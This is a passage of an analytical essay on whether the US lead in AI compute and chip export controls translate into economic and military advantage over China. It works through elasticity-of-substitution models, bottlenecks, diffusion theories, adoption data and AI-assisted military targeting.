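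Quality and quantity also affect each other. In Kremer's model, firms with more reliable workers use more capital, because a machine earns more when fewer mistakes ruin its output. A chip that runs a better model likewise completes more hard tasks, so its owner can afford to pay more for the next chip. Quantity also affects quality if, as Anthropic argues, more compute leads to better models. Export controls could then reduce the number of China's AI workers now and their quality later. As some evidence of this, The Business Times cites sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

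So far, though, a large lead in compute has not produced a steadily growing lead in quality. The lag has stayed within Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months since 2023, and the British estimates suggest it has narrowed for open models since early 2025. This fits Heim's view that a country with few chips can still gather enough for one excellent model. Parrack also thinks the real American edge is compute, not a few months of research. Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls, so this record can't show whether the controls have protected the lead in quality.

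American companies can also run Chinese models with open weights. If one of them is the best value for some kind of work, the country with six times the compute can run six times as many copies of it. Chinese models would push the American lead in completed tasks below the compute ratio only if they did the same work better or more cheaply and their makers kept them closed. Anthropic thinks that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed, although Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of the model's release.

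## Estimating what extra AI workers are worth when other inputs are scarce

Suppose a drug company's laboratory can test 1,000 compounds a week, and its AI workers propose about 1,000 a week. With ten times as many AI workers, the company would have 10,000 proposals a week but could still test only 1,000. It would gain something by testing the most promising tenth, but would not get ten times as many drugs.

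Laboratory time is the bottleneck here, meaning a scarce input that limits output no matter how much the company adds of the others. Machines, energy, data, permits and human approval can also be bottlenecks. In Amodei's example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. The third premise of the workforce argument is that additional AI workers stay valuable in a country that already has a great many. Whether that is true depends on how severe such bottlenecks are.

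### A tenfold rise in AI labour

Economists study this with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. A standard one has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. With AI labour *L*, everything else *X*, and equal weights, output is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*X*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is close to zero, production needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots. When σ is large, plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *Y* = √(*LX*).

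Suppose both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1, and AI labour then rises to 10 while everything else stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and

*Y* = 1 ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the AI labour | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | no limit |

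If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, and the gains from adding AI labour shrink quickly. At 0.5, the first doubling of AI labour raises output by a third, but a doubling from 10 to 20 raises it by only 5 per cent. If one country had six times as many AI workers as another, roughly the compute ratio at the end of 2025, and the two were otherwise alike, it would produce 1.7 times as much at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3 times as much at 2.

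These results assume that the other input doesn't grow. If it tripled while AI labour rose tenfold, output at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4.6 instead of 1.8.

The equal weights are only for illustration. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the ceiling for any set of tasks that AI takes over completely:

highest possible output ÷ present output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

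where *s* is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third. Unlimited AI labour on all of it would raise GDP by less than 20 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3, by half at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75.

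Bottlenecks matter much less when AI workers are few compared with the people doing the same tasks. Suppose that AI workers could do any job in the United States, which has about 165 million human workers, and that 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.6 per cent. Seven million AI workers, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025, would then raise output by 2.5 per cent, and ten times as many would raise it by 24 per cent, nearly ten times the gain.

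The number of AI workers may not stay so small. AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. AI can also do only some tasks, so the gains from adding AI workers to those tasks will start to shrink well before there are as many AI workers as people in the whole workforce.

### Evidence on the elasticity

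The nearest available estimates of the elasticity are for capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and human labour, not for AI workers. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the average at 0.3, a study that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and another that finds 0.5 to 0.7. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

All of these are below 1. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be even lower, because part of the measured flexibility comes from firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. They use a value of 0.3.

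Computers also provide more direct evidence. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Charles Jones makes this point in an article summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American private business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computing became cheaper.

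This is probably the best evidence available, since computing is the existing input most like AI labour. But earlier computers mostly did narrow parts of a task and left the rest to people. An AI agent can sometimes do the whole task, so AI labour could be a better substitute than computers have been. An elasticity somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable assumption for the next few years, so the first three rows of the table are the relevant ones.

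### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy's growth. They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when productivity rises quickly in one industry, as it did in farming, its products become cheap and its share of GDP shrinks. Spending moves to whatever has not improved, and growth comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and people still earn about two-thirds of national income when machines do nearly all tasks.

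Charles Jones's later work calls the hard-to-improve tasks weak links, extending Kremer's O-ring theory from one product to the economy. Growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of them, argues Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti simulate how long this might take:

- If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth rises from 2 to only about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at constant growth.
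- If machines everywhere improve as fast as the computer industry's have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk raise the last figure to 13 per cent.

In the faster case, income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that weak links don't rule out very rapid growth.

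In the same paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the private sector would have lost at least 87 per cent of its later productivity growth. Most of the gain came from using machines for more tasks, and little came from better machines for tasks already automated. By analogy, a country would gain more from AI that can do new kinds of work than from more copies doing the same work. The 87 per cent figure is shaky, though, because they got their history of automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

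Erdil and Besiroglu get far larger gains from almost the same mathematics. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks without limit and the elasticity is 0.5, they calculate a 100-fold rise in output, while the formula in Jones and Tonetti gives a tenfold one. The results differ because the 100-fold figure assumes that all the people and machines AI replaces move to the remaining tenth of tasks, giving each of those tasks ten times the input, while the tenfold figure assumes they add nothing there. If AI does only the third of the economy that is remote work, and the elasticity is 0.3, assuming that everyone moves raises the gain from under 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

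Neither assumption is realistic. A laid-off programmer can retrain as an electrician, but retraining takes time and the programmer may not become a very good one. How quickly a country moves people into work that AI can't do may therefore matter as much as how many AI workers it has.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* falls between the two camps. It forecasts that AI will add 3 to 9 per cent a year to growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks.

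### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei takes bottlenecks more seriously than his phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might suggest. He proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence and lists five things that limit them:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own rate and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones;
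- data, which particle physicists lack, though they have plenty of theories to test;
- complexity, because even a very capable AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now;
- human constraints, such as laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

More AI workers help little with any of these in the short run. Amodei still expects large gains in biology, because he thinks more than half of its progress comes from major discoveries, often new tools or techniques, that are made roughly once a year. He thinks more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. One of his examples is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could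 use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so large numbers of AI copies could work on them in parallel.

CRISPR suggests that good ideas can be scarcer than experiments, though it is only one case, chosen from the successes. Much of a researcher's work is also physical. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Epoch AI judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, and for only one of the five most important. Amodei answers that AI can direct laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. But the number of robots and people then limits how many experiments get done.

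### Human approval

Some bottlenecks exist because people want them. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of laws that forbid using AI in hospitals or courtrooms without adequate human supervision. Even where no law requires supervision, somebody has to take responsibility when things go wrong, which is partly why Inference Magazine expects people to manage teams of AI agents.

If an engineering firm has 100 engineers who can each approve 20 AI-written designs a day, it can use at most 2,000 designs a day. Once its AI workers write that many, adding more to write designs does not increase the number it can use. The firm would do better to have the extra AI workers prepare clear summaries and point out likely faults, which might double the number of designs each engineer can approve.

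Jobs also include tasks that AI can't take over. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the work radiologists do besides reading scans.

A government can remove an approval rule with a vote or a signature, which it can't do with a shortage of factories. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent very rapid growth, because the rewards for relaxing it would be enormous and rival governments would struggle to coordinate restraint. A country that lets AI act without human approval would get more output from the same AI workers, but also more uncaught mistakes.

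Growth models can leave out rules that could stop AI from doing certain jobs. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, accounts for tasks that depend on each other but not for such rules, so its results will be too optimistic wherever the rules are strict.

### Using AI workers to remove bottlenecks

The other input in the production function can grow, because AI workers can design machines, improve factory layouts, write software for robots and find quicker ways to test drugs. Amodei expects intelligence to work around most limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

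Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a related criticism of the Jones and Tonetti model. In the model, new ideas come from a single pool that improves machines at every task, but companies have the strongest reason to innovate where a bottleneck costs them the most. Coey would also add digital workers as an input that grows with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building the model. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

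Epoch AI argues that the largest gains will come from automating ordinary work across the economy. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research and development labour. Research spending accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. If AI could do most jobs, the economy could reinvest the extra output in more machines and AI workers, and might eventually grow ten times as fast as today. Few tasks would hold back the rest, because AI would be working on nearly all of them.

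Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if the hardware and electricity for each AI worker cost no more than about $15,000. They assume that AI workers can fully replace people, that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1, and that the economy saves a fifth of its output. In 2023 they estimated that an AI needing as much computing as a human brain would cost roughly that much. Their calculation leaves out the price of robots. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which is also plausible, such growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

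Data may be one of the easier shortages to overcome. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

The reply that AI can remove its own bottlenecks is convincing over decades, but weaker over the period that matters most to Amodei, who expected the contest with China to come by 2030 at the latest. Factories, power lines and clinical trials take years, so if the contest is that short, most of today's bottlenecks will still be there when it ends, and what each country already has will matter a great deal.

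### What each country already has

China is the world's largest manufacturer. Its factories had 2,027,000 industrial robots at work in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Japan, in second place, has less than a quarter as many. China installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total. American companies installed 38,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and IFR estimates that China installed about ten times as many. The Chinese government's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industrial policy and aims to steer AI research towards physical uses, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

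AI workers that reprogram robots, schedule maintenance or redesign parts therefore have many more machines to work with in China. But China also has far more factory workers. It has 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers, fewer than the United States and far fewer than South Korea's 1,220, according to Hernández Dalas (2026), *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR*. Dividing China's robot stock by that rate implies about 120 million factory workers. People still do much of the work by hand, and AI can't take over that work without more robots. Many robots also repeat one fixed movement, so a count of robots overstates how many AI could improve.

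China also has plenty of electricity, and its data centres are short of chips rather than power. Its supply of chips for other uses is a weakness. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, and a car factory that lacks chips can't finish its cars, however many AI workers it has.

The United States has a great deal of capital. According to Epoch AI, it invests about $5 trillion a year in buildings, equipment and other assets. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. American cloud companies already store data and run software for businesses around the world, so those businesses can use AI workers without buying hardware. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has over ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions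 vary and the gap in total power capacity is much smaller.

Money alone doesn't remove the American bottleneck in manufacturing, because the United States lacks the factories, suppliers and skilled workers that would make more robots worth buying. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of a spot-welding robot system at around $100,000. At that price, matching China's robot installations for 2024 would cost about $30 billion, well under 1 per cent of yearly American investment.

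In software, by contrast, the United States has the customers, companies and cloud infrastructure, and AI is already good at the work. The low ceiling that Jones and Tonetti calculate for software is less of a problem for American companies than it looks, because they sell worldwide.

### Where the next AI worker is worth more

These differences can make an AI worker more valuable in the country that has fewer of them. As an invented example, suppose country A has six units of AI labour and one unit of factories and machines, while country B has one unit of AI labour and two of factories and machines. The production function with equal weights gives:

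| Elasticity | A's output | B's output | Ratio of output | Value of B's next AI worker compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 1.3 to 1 | 22 times |
| 1 | 2.45 | 1.41 | 1.7 to 1 | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 2.97 | 1.46 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a sixfold lead in AI workers gives A only 1.3 times B's output. In software, the other inputs would favour A. If A had two units of them and B had one, the same sixfold lead would give A three times B's output. The same compute ratio can therefore mean very different economic leads in different industries.

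Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and export controls move half a unit of AI labour from B to A. In the manufacturing example, A's output rises by 1 per cent and B's falls by 40 per cent. Severe bottlenecks therefore weaken Heim's claim that a larger AI workforce would bring the United States a broad economic advantage, but they strengthen the claim that chips are worth a lot to China. Someone who accepts everything in Jones's work can still favour the controls as a way to hold China back, but the controls would do much less to make Americans richer.

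The 40 per cent figure is too high because the formula implies that B can't produce anything without AI labour, when people can do most of the tasks that AI workers do. If each country also has one unit of human labour doing those tasks, B loses about 14 per cent and A still gains only 1 per cent.

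## Checking whether the capacity gets used across the economy

The calculations so far have treated every AI worker that a country could run as one that is doing useful work. Chips only set the upper limit. Companies, schools and government agencies decide how close the country comes to it, by giving AI work to do and then using the results:

useful AI workers = deployment capacity × share of capacity running × share of the work that someone uses.

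Suppose country A could run 60 million AI workers and country B 10 million. In A, 40 per cent of the capacity is running and people use half of what it produces. B is short of chips, so it keeps 90 per cent running, and people use 80 per cent of the results. A then has 12 million useful AI workers and B has 7.2 million, so A's lead shrinks from 6 to 1 to 1.7 to 1. These numbers are invented, and in practice owners of expensive chips rarely leave most of them idle for long. Wasted work is harder to notice than idle chips, because a chip is equally busy whether or not anyone uses its output.

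Anthropic counts domestic adoption as one of its four fronts and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use across an economy. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that diffusion matters more to national power than inventing the technology. He thinks power shifts mainly through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which many industries can use in many ways. Governments usually try to dominate the newest industries instead. General-purpose technologies raise productivity slowly, as thousands of firms work out how to use them. Ding argues that the country that gains most has the best "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training and professional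 standards that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt a technology to local needs.

The book tests this on three industrial revolutions:

- Historians often credit Britain's early lead to cotton. Ding emphasises the spread of machinery through many trades, which depended on a large supply of practical mechanics.
- Germany led in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States used machine tools and interchangeable parts in far more industries, and it was the United States that overtook Britain.
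- Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation of why it did not: American firms put computers to work much more widely, and the country had far more software engineers to help them.

Three cases can't settle the matter, and each has other explanations. For example, the United States also had a huge domestic market, and Japan's property and stock bubble collapsed just as the contest was being decided. Still, the Japanese case gives some reason to doubt that a lead in chips implies economic leadership.

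According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argued in a 2023 paper that China is much worse at spreading technology than most accounts suggest. Popular rankings of technological power rely heavily on research spending, patents and famous companies, and China does well on these. Industrial robots don't fit Ding's argument well, since China accounted for more than half of those installed worldwide in 2024.

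Ding's theory is therefore an objection to Heim's reasoning more than to his conclusion. A large stock of chips doesn't bring an economic lead by itself, but according to The Wire China, Ding also believes that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. If he is right, the American lead in useful AI workers could be larger than the lead in compute.

### Why adoption might be slow

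Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to spread slowly everywhere. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from the changes people and organisations make to use those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, train its staff, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

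The main historical example is the electrification of factories. Many early adopters simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned the buildings so that each machine had its own motor and stood where it was needed. Managers and workers also had to learn new jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that counting users exaggerates adoption. They cite a survey that found about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. On this view, a country could double its compute long before its organisations were ready to use what it already had.

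### How quickly agents spread in 2026

Agents have spread much faster than electric motors did. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), AI agents made 83,000 pull requests (proposed software changes) on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise in ten months. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers have also more than doubled their spending of credits on GitHub's agent features since the company began charging by use.

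Programming is the easiest place for agents to spread, though, because the work is already on a computer, tests catch many mistakes, and the users know how to fix the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about workers in other occupations.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) has some evidence on other workers, based on use of Codex, an agent the company originally built for programmers. Between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users outside software development rose 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold among organisations' staff, though both groups started very small. Inside OpenAI, engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025. Legal, finance and recruiting staff did the same around April 2026, and made the switch in much less time.

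This seriously weakens the claim that adoption must take decades, at least where adoption means starting to use the tool. But few workplaces are as favourable to adoption as OpenAI. Its staff have nearly unlimited access, can ask the people who built the product for help, and work for a company that wants the product to succeed. A county hospital has none of these advantages, and OpenAI's data don't show how long a hospital would take to catch up.

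South Korea is a better test because it involves a whole country. Microsoft estimates that the share of working-age South Koreans using generative AI rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later, and attributes much of the increase to models that handle Korean better. South Korea can't have rebuilt its skill infrastructure in a year, so adoption must have been slow partly because the product was not yet good enough.

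### Which countries use AI most

Microsoft defines AI diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It starts from anonymous data on the use of its own software, then adjusts for each country's devices and operating systems, internet access and population.

| Economy | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rank in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
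| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 70.1% | 1 |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% | 2 |
| France | 40.9% | 47.8% | 5 |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 37.1% | 16 |
| United States | 26.3% | 31.3% | 21 |
| Japan | 16.7% | 22.5% | 48 |
| China | 15.4% | 16.4% | 67 (tied) |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% | |

In the second quarter, the United States reached 33 per cent and stayed in 21st place. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) puts the United Arab Emirates at 73.3 per cent for that quarter. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1 per cent, but this matches the first-quarter figure, so it is probably out of date.

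The countries with the most AI compute don't have the largest share of people using AI. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute but ranks behind Hungary in the share of people who use AI. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* partly attributes this to a divide between cities and the countryside. That divide can't explain much of the gap, because use in metropolitan areas averages only 32.9 per cent. If the whole country had matched that rate, it would have moved from 21st place to 19th.

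However, the ranking is a poor guide to how much work AI does in each country. People in Dubai can use chips in Texas, so a country doesn't need its own compute to have many users. The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe the same as someone who runs ten agents all day. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers only selected websites and apps. That leaves out AI built into office programs and companies' own systems, where much of the serious business use could be.

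### China's figures and the AI Plus plan

China's official count of generative AI users is far higher than Microsoft's. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives the China Internet Network Information Center's June figure of more than 700 million users, or over half the population. Microsoft's 16.4 per cent would be around 160 million people.

The two counts disagree by more than it appears because they use different populations. The Chinese percentage is a share of people of all ages. If nearly all 700 million users were between 15 and 64, they would make up about 70 per cent of that age group.

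Microsoft's figure is almost certainly too low. Our World in Data notes that Microsoft's coverage of parts of China is limited. Microsoft's data also show China's share rising by only 0.1 percentage points between late 2025 and early 2026, while the American share rose by 3 points and nearly every other country's rose noticeably. Chinese users also had new models to try in those months, so it is more likely that the data missed new users than that growth nearly stopped. The official total may be too high. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) makes clear that the total is an estimate, and a broad definition of "user" would make it larger.

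Even if the official user count is right, it mostly reflects light use. According to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026), 76 per cent of users use AI to answer questions, while 32.5 per cent use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

The number of users is a poor measure of how much AI workers are used, because 1 per cent of users could need more compute for agents than all of them need for chatting. As a rough calculation, if each of the 700 million users asked five questions a day, at the 4,000 tokens a message that Epoch AI assumed for ChatGPT, they would use 14 trillion tokens. If 7 million of them each gave an agent one day's work, at 2.7 million tokens per workday, the agents would use 19 trillion.

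Growth in users is also slowing. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports 602 million users at the end of 2025, up 142 per cent in a year, so the first half of 2026 added only about a sixth to that number. Further growth in AI work will have to come mainly from people using AI for more tasks. There is some sign of this in People's Daily's report that use of general AI assistants and office tools more than doubled in a year.

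The Chinese government wants AI to be used much more widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. According to Chan, the plan covers factories, hospitals, government offices, drug discovery, research and education. Beijing can drive adoption through state-owned companies and local officials in a way that Washington can't.

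By June 2026, over 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers were using AI, according to People's Daily. "Larger" means annual revenue of roughly $3 million or more, so the category includes many modest firms. The figure covers uses from product design to quality inspection, and a factory with one camera that spots scratched parts may count the same as one that AI has helped to reorganise from end to end. Adoption-rate targets also reward officials for getting AI installed, whether or not it makes factories more productive. This is close to the weakness Ding describes, in which a country does well on the indicators its government watches but benefits less from the technology than those indicators suggest.

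### Unused chips or unmet demand

A better test of use is whether a country has a surplus or a shortage of compute. Idle chips and falling rental prices suggest that it has more than its organisations can use, while waiting lists, strict usage limits and high prices for old chips suggest a shortage.

The short-run effect of export controls on an economy depends largely on whether its existing chips are fully used. If China's chips are all in use and its companies are turning customers away, each chip the controls keep out removes some useful work, but if China has idle chips, keeping out a few more changes very little. Likewise, extra chips add to US economic output only if someone has work for them.

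In China, the evidence points towards a shortage. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese laboratories name scarce compute as a main constraint and blame the export controls for it. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the executives have an interest in denying it, since the Chinese government would rather hear that the controls have failed. However, their complaint is mostly about developing better models, and a laboratory can be short of training chips while a provincial data centre has spare ones. China also has vacant data centre buildings, but these are not evidence of idle chips.

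China's supply of AI compute is also growing quickly. 王 puts it at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second, so this equals about 2.2 million H100s at 16-bit precision or 1.1 million at 8-bit. This is roughly consistent with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. A supply that nearly triples in a year could grow faster than demand, so a shortage in early 2026 doesn't mean there will be one in 2027.

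### Hours of work and productivity

Busy chips may still produce very little of value, so it helps to measure how much work people have handed over to AI. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults, and one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2 or 3 percentage points.

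The United States has about 165 million workers, so the survey's figure of one in five implies that some 33 million delegate tasks to AI. The total amount of work depends on how much each delegates. If each delegates an hour a week, the total equals the work of about 825,000 full-time employees. If each delegates a full day a week, it equals the work of 6.6 million. OpenAI's chips alone could have run perhaps 13 million AI workers at the end of 2025, though that estimate is very uncertain. The survey is therefore compatible with a large amount of unused capacity, but it leaves out work that nobody did before AI made it cheap.

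OpenAI's study gets closer to measuring hours. In May 2026, 80.6 per cent of the individual Codex users it sampled made at least one request that would have taken a person more than half an hour, and 25.6 per cent made at least one that would have taken more than eight hours. OpenAI sampled 0.1 per cent of users and estimated these times with a language model, and it describes the estimates as directional rather than exact. A single long request puts a user in the higher group, and the study doesn't count how many of those requests succeeded.

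Some of OpenAI's other figures measure the resources used for the work more than its value. The heaviest 1 per cent of Codex users at the company regularly run more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread across several agents. In its research department, the median user produced 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this does not mean that OpenAI's researchers were getting 56 times as much done.

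The measure that ultimately matters is productivity, or output per hour of human work. As a rough guide, the productivity gain is the share of working hours in which people use AI multiplied by how much more they produce in those hours. If people use AI in 3.5 per cent of hours, the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, and produce 30 per cent more in those hours, productivity rises by about 1 per cent. If they used it in half of all hours with the same effect, productivity would rise by 15 per cent. A country can therefore gain a great deal by using AI in more of its work, even if the AI doesn't improve.

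Self-reports of productivity are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools than without them. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date, but people have presumably not become better at judging their own speed. Counts of output can also mislead. Microsoft found that programmers worldwide uploaded code 78 per cent more often in early 2026 than a year earlier, which could mean more software, smaller and more frequent uploads, or more mistakes to fix.

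### Whether agents can do the integration themselves

Supporters of the workforce argument have a good reply to this history, which is that agents can help companies adopt them. An agent can read a company's old programs, connect two databases that were never meant to work together, convert the files and write instructions for the staff. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, and early computers couldn't write their own software. If much of the delay in earlier revolutions came from a shortage of people who could do such work, companies may need far less time to adopt agents.

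OpenAI's study offers some direct support. More than a quarter of the company's business staff's Codex use was engineering or coding, including automation and data work they would once have asked a specialist to do. These employees were adapting their tools to their own jobs, which is very close to what Ding's ordinary engineers do.

Agents can't do all the reorganising. An agent can prepare a hospital's records for use by AI in an afternoon, but it can't give itself permission to read them, accept liability for a wrong dose or persuade two departments to merge. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) presents the design of organisations as the open question, even though Microsoft sells agents and would like adoption to look easy. Adoption will probably be very fast in software, marketing and small new companies, and much slower wherever a change needs many people's agreement.

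If agents take over most of the integration, compute becomes more important, because a country with more AI workers can also assign more of them to spreading AI through its economy. But agents would also make Ding's skill infrastructure less scarce. That would help China most, because by Ding's account it has the weaker supply of engineers. Chinese companies would then have plenty of ways to use AI but too few chips to run it on, so export controls would hurt China more than they do while adoption is slow.

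## Judging the effect on military power

Armed forces, like hospitals and factories, have to learn to use AI. Many supporters of the chip controls care most about military uses, and Amodei said his aim was to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

AI workers can add to military strength directly, by attacking and defending computer networks, analysing intelligence, planning operations and controlling drones. They can also add to it indirectly, through weapons research and production and the economy that pays for both. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, makes this distinction for new technologies in general in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he said it was unclear whether military returns rise in proportion to how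 advanced a country's AI is.

They probably do for some uses and not for others:

| Use | Value of adding AI workers | What else decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | High, until the easier flaws are gone | People to check and fix them |
| Breaking into one network | Moderate | Quality of the model |
| Analysing images and messages | High, until AI has covered them all | Sensors that collect them |
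| Planning operations | Low | Quality of the model, commanders' judgement |
| Flying small drones | Very low | Chips on board, number of drones |
| Designing weapons | Possibly high | Tests and experiments |
| Building weapons | Low in the short run | Factories and parts |

### Intelligence, planning and drones

In the war with Iran, American targeting software seems to have been able to process targets much faster than American forces struck them. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives an official's figures for how many targets the military could process in a day: under 100 at first, 1,000 with image recognition, and 5,000 once the Pentagon's Maven system included Anthropic's Claude. American forces struck just over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. If the figures are comparable, Maven could handle about 15 times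 as many targets as the forces hit, so more AI workers on the same job would have added very little. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also notes that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

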